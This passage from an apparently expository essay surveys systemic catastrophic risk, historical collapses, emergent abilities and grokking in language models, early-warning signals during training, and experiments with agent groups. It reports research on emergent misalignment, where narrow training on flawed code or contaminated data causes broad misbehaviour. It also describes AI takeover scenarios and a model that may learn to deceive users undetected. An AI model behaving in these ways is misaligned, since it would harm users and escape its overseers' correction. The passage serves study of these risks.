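Nobody has units for measuring these factors on a global scale, so the formula is useful mainly as a checklist. It implies that people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard itself, for example by strengthening a city's houses. Liu and his co-authors concede that this doesn't work for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that would make the region around the Earth uninhabitable.

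Multiplying the factors also implies that each can change separately, which is often untrue. In one of the paper's examples, AI surveillance might help the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. It could also make nuclear war more likely if it revealed the location of nuclear weapons that a state had thought were hidden.

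Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come from omission, such as the lack of public investment in foods that need little sunlight to produce. Others come from negligence, such as worldwide reliance on a few uniform staple crops that one disease could destroy. States keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. For example, a state may keep its nuclear force ready to launch on warning to deter an attack, even though this raises the risk of accidental war.

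*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) instead classifies catastrophes by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people did not prevent or limit it. In the case of a large asteroid, harvests fail because dust from the impact spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, and people cannot prevent the impact because they lack the technology to deflect the asteroid.

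A volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war could ruin harvests by blocking sunlight. A list of hazards would put these dangers under separate headings, and different experts would probably study them. The classification by Avin and colleagues shows that a food supply that needed little sunlight would help against both. They add that this does not by itself make such a food supply a priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each event also matter.

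The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction has also used this approach. According to the essay *What could go wrong?*, it published a report in 2023 on hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe when combined with corresponding vulnerabilities and exposures.

### The fragile world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) argues that civilisation could collapse without drawing a black ball, because the accumulation of useful technologies can make society fragile. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost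 certain.

He starts with a system that needs all of its parts. If part *i* fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ).

If each part of a system independently has a 1% chance of failing, and the system needs every part, then a system of 10 parts fails about 10% of the time and a system of 100 parts about 63% of the time. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and remote servers, and a fault in any of these can affect many farms at once.

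The formula leaves out backups. If each of the 100 parts has an independent spare that also fails 1% of the time, the system fails about 1% of the time instead of 63%. Growing complexity therefore makes a system fragile only if people don't add spares, or if the spares share a flaw with the parts they back up.

Manheim gives an economic reason to expect too few spares. A company that fails loses at most its own value, while the damage to everyone else may be far larger, so it pays for less safety than society would want. Companies may also not know that their suppliers share a dependency. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. Later research on other companies found that 12–13% of their direct suppliers depended on the same second-tier suppliers.

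Moderate investment in safety could even make the worst outcome more severe. If failures become rarer but do not stop, society has more time to build more systems on a hidden weakness and to forget the older methods it would need to fall back on. Farmers who have used computer-controlled irrigation for thirty years may no longer have the equipment or skills to manage without it.

Manheim says his hypothesis fails if new technologies in every critical field favour robustness over efficiency, if resources become so abundant that robustness requires only a small share of them, or if engineers learn to find weaknesses in advance. He adds that even if fragility increases, collapse also requires that simpler replacements are unavailable, that systems become too complex for people to repair before they fail, and that failures either trigger one another or share a cause.

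He acknowledges that computer networks are already an exception to the trend, because engineers designed them to tolerate faults. The pigment shortage is good evidence of a hidden common dependency, but the car industry survived it. The word "inevitable" is also less informative than it seems, because any danger whose yearly probability stays above some fixed level, however low, will eventually strike. Whether this takes a century or a million years depends on how fast fragility grows, which the paper does not estimate.

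### Synchronous failure

In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) try to explain why several crises might happen at once. They point to three long-term trends: human activity is growing relative to the Earth's resources, connections between societies are becoming denser and faster, and institutions and technologies are becoming more alike. These trends put societies under several slow pressures at the same time. A society changes suddenly when the combined pressure exceeds its capacity to cope, and the disruption spreads to other societies through the connections between them.

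Their main example is 2008, when crude oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June, then fell below $50 by the end of the year. They argue that these price swings were linked to the banking crisis of the same months. Years of easy credit had raised demand for oil and helped speculators push up its price. Cheap oil had earlier made it practical to build distant suburbs in California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida, where many residents had weak finances and long drives to work. When American petrol passed $4 a gallon in June 2008, more of them defaulted on their mortgages, and securities backed by those mortgages lost value.

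Credit and oil demand clearly affected each other, but the claim about petrol is weaker. American house prices had peaked in 2006, and the market for risky mortgages was already in severe trouble in 2007, before petrol reached $4. High fuel prices may have worsened the defaults, but they did not start them. Homer-Dixon and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what triggered the crisis. They also drew their pattern partly from the events of 2008, so those events cannot independently test it. An independent test would require measuring the pressures in advance and predicting which systems would fail together.

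Their second example is the food crisis of the same year. The average world price of food nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008 because of bad weather, expensive oil and the use of crops for fuel. Several countries then banned food exports to protect their own people. Each ban made sense for the country that imposed it, but together the bans worsened the shortage and pushed prices up further.

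### Amplification and latent risk

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, connect this work to much larger catastrophes. As a rough guide, they count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 10% of humanity, about 800 million people today. They define hazards more broadly than Liu and his co-authors do, including dangers that arise inside the global system, such as nuclear weapons and advanced AI. They treat exposure as part of vulnerability because air travel, for instance, can spread one city's epidemic around the world.

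They also add *amplification*, in which a hazard causes far more damage than its direct impact. For example, smoke from a nuclear war could cool the planet, and the resulting famine might reach countries far from the fighting. The other addition is *latent risk*, which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, governments might cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a later war or economic collapse stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly when people were least able to cope.

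Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that vulnerability to global catastrophe is growing because the world is more connected, less diverse and more dependent on advanced technology. For example, the number of air passengers rose from two billion a year in 2000 to four billion in 2019. They accept that connections also protect against small shocks, since a region with a poor harvest can import food. But as in the models of lending between banks, the same connections can spread the damage from large shocks.

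The direction of each trend is well documented, but its net effect on catastrophic risk is not, because nobody has subtracted the effect of improvements such as faster vaccine development, better weather forecasts and larger emergency funds. Arnscheidt and colleagues do not claim to have built a complete causal model. Their framework does not produce a probability, but it can help a government find weaknesses that a list of hazards would miss.

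### Decisive and accumulative risk from AI

Systemic risks can develop within minutes, as the flash crash did, or over many years. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* existential risk. In the decisive case, an advanced AI system causes one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

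Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario combines manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists similar long-term dangers, including mass unemployment, the concentration of power and growing dependence on AI for thinking. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over institutions run by AI, is another danger of this kind.

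The distinction between decisive and accumulative danger affects what people should try to prevent. If the danger is decisive, safety depends mainly on how the most capable AI systems behave, but if it is accumulative, even perfect control of those systems could leave society exposed to harm from many weaker ones. Kasirzadeh sees the accumulative view as a way to reconcile people who worry about present harms with people who worry about extinction, because present harms could be early steps towards an existential catastrophe.

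The accumulative hypothesis resembles the model of a lake that drifts towards its tipping point until an ordinary storm pushes it over, and it suggests a similar test. If AI is wearing down society's resilience, society should take increasingly long to recover from shocks of similar size, such as cyberattacks on hospitals or waves of false information. Level or shorter recovery times would count against the hypothesis, at least for the kinds of shock measured.

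### What past collapses show

Tainter explained collapse by the diminishing returns on complexity. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and infrastructure, all of which need food and money. They adopt the easiest and most effective solutions first, so each later addition brings less benefit for the resources it uses. Eventually a society uses most of its surplus to maintain its existing arrangements. It then has little left for emergencies, and some of its people may do better by abandoning those arrangements.

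Rome is one of Tainter's main cases. Conquest at first paid for itself through plunder, but a large empire had to pay its garrisons every year out of taxes on farming. When taxes fell short, emperors put less silver in the coins, which went from almost pure under Augustus to less than 5% silver by about 270 CE. Tainter also found diminishing returns in modern societies. He divided American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health care, and this ratio fell by more than half between 1930 and 1982.

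The coins show that the Roman state was short of money, but not that complexity caused the shortage. The eastern half of the empire also had an elaborate administration, and it lasted almost a thousand years longer than the western half. The health figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because life expectancy cannot keep rising in proportion to spending. The ratio of life expectancy to spending would fall even if every extra dollar were well spent.

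Samuel Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the lifetimes of 41 empires roughly fit a model in which an old empire is as likely to end in the next year as a young one. The empires lasted about 220 years on average. Under this model, an empire with that average lifespan has about a 20% chance of ending within the next 50 years.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) examines a much larger sample of more than 300 premodern states and reaches a different conclusion. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed, then levelled off. The paper suggests possible reasons, including environmental damage, rising complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich an elite at everyone else's expense, but the data on ages cannot show which mattered most.

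Gaps in the record could also produce part of the pattern. A state that lasted only ten years was less likely to leave inscriptions or appear in a chronicle. If many such states are missing, young states look safer than they were, and the risk seems to rise with age. A state could also end without societal collapse, if a conqueror or a new dynasty took over while most farmers carried on as before.

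Luke Kemp, who worked on both Scheffer's study and that of Arnscheidt and colleagues, examined more than 400 societies over 5,000 years for his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that large hierarchical societies become fragile as elites extract more and more from everyone else. Ordinary people often did better after a collapse, and he notes that people grew taller after the fall of Rome. This usefully corrects histories based on the writings of elites who had lost their position. The gain in height does not mean that the collapse was harmless, since the survivors may have been taller partly because fewer people shared the land.

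Even famous accounts of collapse can turn out to be wrong. Avin and colleagues cite Easter Island as a society that overused its palm trees and destroyed its own food supply. In 2024, researchers who studied the genomes of 15 islanders found no sign of the population crash that this account places in the 1600s. Their results fit a small population that grew steadily until the 1860s, when slave raids and disease devastated the island.

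### The recovery objection

The main objection to treating collapse as an existential risk is that past collapses were regional and people recovered from them.

| Event | What ended | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Late Bronze Age collapse, about 1200 BCE | The Hittite Empire and the Mycenaean palaces, along with writing in Greece for some four centuries | Egypt and Assyria, in weaker form |
| Southern Maya collapse, about 750–950 CE | Most of the great cities of the southern lowlands | Cities further north, and the Maya people |
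| Fall of the Western Roman Empire, 5th century | Central government in western Europe | The eastern empire, until 1453 |
| Black Death in Europe, 1347–1351 | The lives of about a third of the population | Most states, the Church and trade |

Population size is another reason to expect humanity to survive. If a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people today, about eight million would remain, roughly the world's population when farming began. These survivors would also have books, tools and domesticated crops, which their ancestors had to create. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an analysis in which permanent collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

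Homer-Dixon and colleagues reply that damaged societies in the past recovered by drawing food, money and knowledge from regions that the crisis had not reached. Because the world is now one tightly coupled system, a major crisis could affect nearly all of it and leave no such regions. Kemp makes a similar argument and adds that modern states have nuclear weapons and most people no longer know how to grow their own food.

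Arnscheidt and colleagues describe how a collapse might become permanent. Industrial growth began with easily reached coal and oil, most of which people have used up. Survivors might therefore be unable to industrialise again, although they could salvage metal from ruined cities instead of mining it. Extinction could follow if the survivors lived in scattered groups. Eight million people living in one place would be plenty to survive, but a group of a few dozen could die out after one bad harvest or epidemic. A group may also need far more members to farm and defend itself than to avoid inbreeding.

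This reply gives good reason not to assume that recovery would be as easy as before, but it does not show that recovery would fail. Arnscheidt and colleagues call extinction "a high bar" and describe any reasoning about a world after collapse as speculative. The claim that nowhere lies outside the system is also true only to a degree. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, 2022) found that Australia, New Zealand and a few smaller islands could probably still feed their people after a severe loss of sunlight. But these places rely on imported fuel and machinery, so their chances would depend on how long they could farm without them.

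Homer-Dixon and colleagues agree that crises sometimes encourage innovation and leave societies better off, as more optimistic accounts hold, but point out that many past societies missed the opportunity or found the wrong solution. They describe the present as a race between humanity's problems and its ability to solve them, and do not claim to know the outcome.

### Extrapolation from heavy-tailed records

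Researchers can also try to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster from the sizes of smaller ones. Records of wars and epidemics are often heavy-tailed, and many roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x falls as x^−a. The exponent a determines how much rarer larger events are.

| Exponent a | An event 10 times larger is rarer by a factor of | 100 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
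|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Small errors in the power-law exponent a become large errors in the estimated chance of a global catastrophe, because most recorded events are far smaller. Suppose a researcher estimates that a equals 1 from 50 events that each killed at least 1,000 people. The estimated chance that such an event kills at least a billion people is then one in a million. But with only 50 events, the 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 0.72 to 1.28, which corresponds to a chance between about one in 21,000 and about one in 48 million.

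*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) made such an extrapolation from 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. It estimated a at 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. If wars continue to start and grow as they did in that period, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is about 1,300 years, but plausible values range from about 400 years to more than 11,000. The deadliest war in the data, the Second World War, had about 17 million battle deaths, so the estimate extends the curve to an event about 60 times larger.

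The calculation also assumes that the same curve continues beyond the data. The curve has to end somewhere, because no war can kill more people than are alive. It could bend upwards if very large wars work differently from smaller ones. Nearly all of the recorded deaths came from conventional weapons, whereas famine after a nuclear war would result from a loss of sunlight, which no war in the record has caused.

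### Why survivors see no extinctions

History contains no human extinctions, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because nobody could have observed one. Suppose intelligent species evolve on 1,000 planets and 90% die out before they learn to write. Historians on the 100 remaining planets would all find that their species had never gone extinct, and survivors would find the same thing if only 1% had died out.

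The same effect can distort the record of events that nearly caused extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that disasters likely to have wiped out our ancestors will be under-represented in humanity's recent past, because if they had happened more often, we would probably not be here to count them. An estimate of their probability based on that period would therefore be too low. This matters much less for small earthquakes or regional wars, which would have left plenty of observers.

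Humanity's long survival is still evidence about natural risks. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) started from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower, and probably below one in 87,000.

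"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" uses humanity's survival for 200,000 years to set upper limits on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. It finds that observer selection is unlikely to change these limits much. The limits also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals, whose disappearance people can observe in fossils. But they apply only to dangers that were present throughout those 200,000 years, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, and humanity would probably have survived that long even if they carried a yearly extinction risk of one in a thousand.

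## Experiments on emergence and sudden change in single AI models

AI researchers can train a small neural network hundreds of times, whereas historians cannot rerun a civilisation with one condition changed. The researchers can vary the network's size, data or random starting weights, and save a copy at any step. Their experiments concern two kinds of sudden change. Some abilities seem to appear only in larger models, and some abilities and faults appear partway through the training of a single model.

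### Abilities that appear with scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. They collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it.

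Three-digit addition is a typical example of an emergent ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly connection weights) answered 1% of the problems correctly. A model with 13 billion parameters answered 8% correctly, and one with 175 billion answered 80%.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on the model family. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 began to do better than guessing at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion. On a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its design was at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had suggested,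 so GPT-3's failure had been weak evidence that models of its design could not learn the task.

### The dispute over scoring

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that scoring could hide gradual progress. If a test accepts only a perfect answer, a model gets no credit for coming closer to one. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) turned this into a general challenge in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

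A language model produces text one token, or short piece of text, at a time. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is that probability to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 6.5 | 1.3% |
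| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

Accuracy per token rises in equal steps, but most of the rise in perfect answers comes in the last step. A small test makes the change look even sharper. At 50% accuracy per token, a model will get no answers right on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so it will seem to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct each answer, and reported that the jumps became smooth improvements. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable scoring method. This shows that a sharp curve can arise without a sharp change in the network, but not that every sharp curve does.

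Berti and colleagues find weaknesses in the case against sudden abilities. If a model answers 2724 to the sum 4237 + 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Counting wrong tokens may therefore favor answers that look right over answers that are numerically close. Schaeffer and his co-authors also set a demanding threshold for sudden change in part of their analysis, requiring the total rise in score to be 100 times the median step between successive models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5. Some tasks, including translation from French to English, still showed a sharp jump on measures that gave partial credit.

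Anyone who needs correct sums cares about whole answers, so a model can suddenly become more useful to them even when it improves gradually. Whether the underlying improvement is gradual matters more to forecasters. If accuracy per token rises smoothly, a developer can extend that trend and calculate how often a larger model will answer perfectly. The forecast will still be rough, because a small error in predicted accuracy per token can cause a large error in the predicted share of perfect answers. For ten-token answers with independent errors, 90% accuracy per token gives about 35% perfect answers, and 95% gives about 60%.

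### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Later experiments, reviewed by Berti and colleagues, suggest that scoring explains only part of the pattern. Zhao and others (2026) trained 200 to 250 small networks at each of several sizes on counting and addition. They used different random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and other chance features of training. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size.

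Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 10%. If the share of successes rises from 20% to 80% as networks grow, the average score rises from 26% to 74%. A developer who trains only one network at each size could instead see a jump from 10% to 90%, or no change. Zhao and others found similar high- and low-scoring groups when they partly reset the final layers of two trained language models and trained them further with 80 different seeds. The groups remained under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method had not created them.

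Sun and Wang (2025) looked for sharp jumps in ability across thousands of published models and found none on any of 12 tests. This is good evidence against a single size at which all models gain an ability, but weaker evidence against jumps within a model family, because pooling families that improve at different sizes would blur each family's jump.

Gu and others (2025) provide better evidence of a real threshold. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition also appeared in the model's error on new text, a continuous measure.

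They explain the threshold by the network's limited capacity. Training uses that capacity where it reduces the total error most. While the biographies are rare, learning more about web text reduces the error more, so the network stores almost none of them. Above the threshold, learning the biographies becomes the better use of capacity. They derived from this reasoning how the critical share falls as models grow. Their explanation goes further than a comparison with freezing water because it connects the threshold to quantities that researchers can set and measure. However, the biographies are artificial, and most abilities are harder to separate from the rest of the training data.

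A second kind of threshold comes from a network's structure. *Transformers*, the networks behind most language models, process text in a series of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. The paper offers this as a counterexample to the claim that emergent abilities are a mirage. It shows that real thresholds can exist, but the researcher built the task to need several steps in a fixed order.

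A developer who wants to predict a jump might use the model's overall error during training, called the *loss*. Du and others (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found that performance on some tests began to rise sharply once the loss fell below a certain level, often regardless of size. Elhady and others (2025) found an exception. They continued to train a language model on Basque, either alone or mixed with 20% English. The two versions became almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the version with English gained eight percentage points on a set of tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000. Training on Basque alone had quickly damaged the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and the damage did not show up in the loss on Basque text.

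### What should count as emergence

Most of this evidence consists of curves of test scores or error. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that no such curve, smooth or abrupt, can show whether an ability is emergent. In their view, emergence requires a system to reorganise in a way that allows a shorter description of it. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from bulk properties such as its pressure, and this kind of description does not require a sudden change. The equivalent in a neural network would be a few internal variables that predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights.

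Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish systems that get their structure from interactions between simple, similar parts, such as water, from systems that absorb it from a complex environment, such as language models. Training adjusts each of a language model's weights separately to fit a vast amount of text, so an impressive ability may reflect structure that was already in the text. They also do not count it as emergence when a program starts working only after a programmer adds the last missing piece.

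The comparison with physical phase transitions has further problems. Temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines its size, its training text and millions or billions of changing weights. It is also unclear whether models have distinct phases like ice and liquid water.

One of Krakauer and colleagues' best candidates for emergence is a small network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. Others later described it as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, which would make it much less compact. Krakauer and colleagues also see only weak evidence that the network uses this representation to predict moves.

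More recent work comes closer to their standard. Berti and colleagues describe a mechanism that Yang and others (2025) found in models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Early layers convert particular words into abstract symbols, middle layers continue the pattern of symbols, and later layers convert the predicted symbol back into a word. In one task, researchers could read the symbol from the network's internal activity with over 98% accuracy, even for words they had not used to build their decoder. Four smaller GPT-2 models lacked robust versions of the first stage and performed poorly. The models therefore differed in internal organisation as well as ability, which researchers could not have established from test scores alone. Researchers have yet to test most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list in this way.

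### Grokking and other transitions during training

Alethea Power and others (2022) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks soon memorised the training examples and answered all of them correctly, but did badly on new sums. Their scores on new sums rose steeply only after much more training. This delayed, abrupt improvement is called *grokking*.

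Neel Nanda and others (2023) examined the inside of such a network and found that it had learned to represent numbers as rotations and add them by combining the rotations. The network had begun to develop this method while it still scored poorly on new sums. The essay *deep learning and precipitation reactions* describes the usual phases as memorisation, the formation of a circuit (a group of connections that performs a specific calculation) and cleanup, in which the network loses memorised answers that are no longer useful. An abrupt change in behaviour can therefore follow a gradual change inside the network.

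Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. By adding more facts to the training data, Abramov and others (2025) produced it on questions that require a model to combine several real-world facts. The causes of grokking are easier to study than those of abilities that appear with scale, because researchers can compare the same network before and after the change.

Researchers can also test how much the timing of an event matters, which an ecologist could do only with many identical lakes. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers copied a partly trained network and kept training both copies with different random influences, such as the order of the examples. Copies made early in training ended in separate regions of low error, while copies made late stayed in the same region. In related work, temporarily corrupting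 the training data early on did permanent damage, but the damage from similar corruption later was reversible.

Some sudden changes occur in how signals pass through a network, not in how it learns. After 100 layers, a signal that weakens by 10% at each layer falls to less than one part in 37,000 of its original strength, while one that strengthens by 10% at each layer grows to almost 14,000 times its original strength. The critical point lies between these cases, where each layer leaves the signal's strength unchanged. Similarly, a branching process is at its critical point when each failure triggers one more on average.

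Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, measured 80 image classifiers and found that those closer to the critical point were generally more accurate. Newer networks were closer to it but had also improved in many other ways, so the correlation alone cannot show that closeness improves accuracy. They also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with an added penalty for distance from the critical point, and accuracy improved. This is stronger evidence that closeness improves accuracy, though only on a simple task, and it does not concern the sudden appearance of an ability.

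Networks can lose abilities suddenly too. In *Phase transitions in neural networks pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) found a sharp transition to failure as they removed connections. Berti and colleagues describe a comparison of about 40 compression methods in which language models performed well until 55–65% of their individual weights were gone, then deteriorated quickly. Larger models tolerated more compression. A developer who shrinks a model to save money could therefore see little harm at each step until a small further reduction severely degrades its performance.

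### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow task. In the best-known example, from 2025, researchers trained language models to write code with security flaws, and the models then misbehaved in many other ways. "Emergent" here refers to the spread of misbehaviour beyond the task, whether or not it increases with model size or starts suddenly.

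Berti and colleagues report that narrow training or slight contamination of the training data can cause misalignment that carries over to other tasks. A developer who tested such a model only on the task it had just learned could miss most of the damage. To show that the flawed examples cause the misalignment, researchers need to give another copy of the model the same amount of training on harmless examples of the same task. If both copies misbehave, the cause may be further training of any kind.

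*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) draws on research into when such changes happen, within a speculative theory that also covers the chemistry of early life. In that research, models learned the misbehaviour within a narrow window of training, and their behaviour changed after a peak in the *gradient norm*, which measures how steeply the error changes as the weights change. If the peak reliably came first, a developer could stop training and inspect the model before it became harmful.

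Part of the delay could come from how researchers measure behaviour. A sample of 100 answers will contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time if one answer in 1,000 is harmful, but less than 1% of the time if one in 20 is. Behaviour may therefore start to change well before a small test can detect it. Researchers could check this by collecting many more answers from copies of the model saved around the time of the peak.

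Researchers also need to compare the peak with what happens during harmless training, because a gradient norm can rise whenever a model begins to learn something new, including something useful. If the same peak appears when a model learns to write secure code, a developer can infer from it that the model is changing, but not that it is becoming misaligned.

### Warning signals during training

*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) proposes a signal that developers can calculate during training. They choose a set of examples (the *probe set*) and repeatedly measure the network's error on each one. Because a new ability affects many examples at once, the errors on those examples should begin to rise and fall together before the average error drops.

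To detect this, they calculate how the errors vary together over a recent window of training steps. The result is a table of numbers, a covariance matrix, whose *eigenvalues* give the strength of each independent pattern of fluctuation. They then calculate two statistics:

spectral heat capacity = the variance of the eigenvalues

participation ratio = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares)

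Suppose there are four examples. If all four eigenvalues equal 1, the errors fluctuate in four equally strong patterns, the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If the eigenvalues are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, nearly all the fluctuation follows one shared pattern, the heat capacity is 2.43 and the participation ratio is about 1.2. Hennick and Corlouer use the rise in heat capacity as the warning, and the participation ratio to estimate how many patterns the change involves.

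They prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions, in which the network's current state gradually loses stability and critical slowing down occurs. First-order transitions, in which a system jumps between two separate states, need not produce any slowing, as when a storm tips a lake into another state while its nutrient level stays the same. An accompanying post, *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, argues that the signal can still help with some first-order transitions, because a network may turn towards a new solution before it makes much progress in that direction.

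*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in training produces continuous (second-order) transitions in networks with one hidden layer, a layer between input and output, and discontinuous (first-order) transitions in networks with more. Modern language models have many layers, so a method that works on shallow networks may fail on them. The proof covers only this trade-off, however, and does not show that every new ability in a deep network arrives without warning.

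Hennick and Corlouer tested their signal in four settings: grokking, emergent misalignment, a simplified kind of network whose mathematics researchers understand well, and the formation of *induction heads*, which are parts of a language model that continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. According to the post, the signal worked in essentially all of them without adjustment.

Researchers already knew about almost all of these transitions and could reproduce them, so they could choose suitable examples in advance and check whether the signal came before the change. Someone looking for an unknown danger does not know which examples to choose. For instance, a probe set of arithmetic problems might reveal nothing about a model that was learning to deceive its users. The post acknowledges this problem and notes that it also affects other detection methods.

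A reader of the post also suggested that errors could begin to move together even when a network learns a skill gradually, so the signal might detect learning in general rather than sudden change. A developer might still find that useful, but would get many alarms from ordinary progress.

Other researchers look for signals in the weights. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, treat training as the random evolution of a matrix of weights to explain how a few strong patterns emerge from an initially random mixture. Xu (2026), in *The Spectral Edge Thesis*, proposes a related theory of transitions during training and reports that 19 of its 20 quantitative predictions were correct. The theory needs independent tests on models that were not used to develop it, because predictions that succeed on known transitions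 can fail on new ones.

### From repeatable runs to frontier models

Researchers can test warning signals much better on small networks than on lakes or beehives, because they can train hundreds of networks. The beehive study had only five surviving colonies in which to count false alarms. If researchers trained 300 networks that underwent no transition and saw no false alarms, they could be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate was below about 1%. They could train another 300 that did undergo a transition and count how many transitions came without a warning.

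Researchers can also return to a copy of the model saved just before a warning and continue training it with the original data, without suspicious examples, or with only the random seed changed. If the transition always occurs with the original data and never without the suspicious examples, those examples are part of its cause. If it occurs with only some seeds, the warning means that the transition is more likely but not certain. Researchers cannot make these comparisons using records of past climates and societies.

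These advantages shrink as models grow. A company may train only one model of a given size with a given method, so nobody has 300 comparable runs from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. Rates from small networks might not apply, since a large model develops more abilities at once and a small probe set covers less of its behaviour. Developers could rerun parts of a large training run from saved copies of the model, but each rerun costs money and covers only that part of training.

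In the work described here, no warning signal predicted a harmful change in a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, before the change happened. OpenAI identified much of what its agents had learned in training only after the Hugging Face attack, which shows how far practice can be from predicting such changes.

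## Experiments on groups of AI agents

The logs of the Hugging Face attack could not show what each agent would have done without its peers. Researchers can answer that kind of question by building their own groups of agents. They can run the same model alone and in a group, control the answers of a few members, and repeat the run many times.

### Conventions without a leader

A convention is a shared habit that could just as well have been different, such as driving on the left. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models form conventions when nobody organises them. The usual group had 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained points if the letters matched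 and lost points if they did not. Each agent saw its last five encounters in its prompt but was not told that it belonged to a group.

With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use a single letter. This took no more than 15 rounds with three of the models and longer with Llama 2, the least advanced. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

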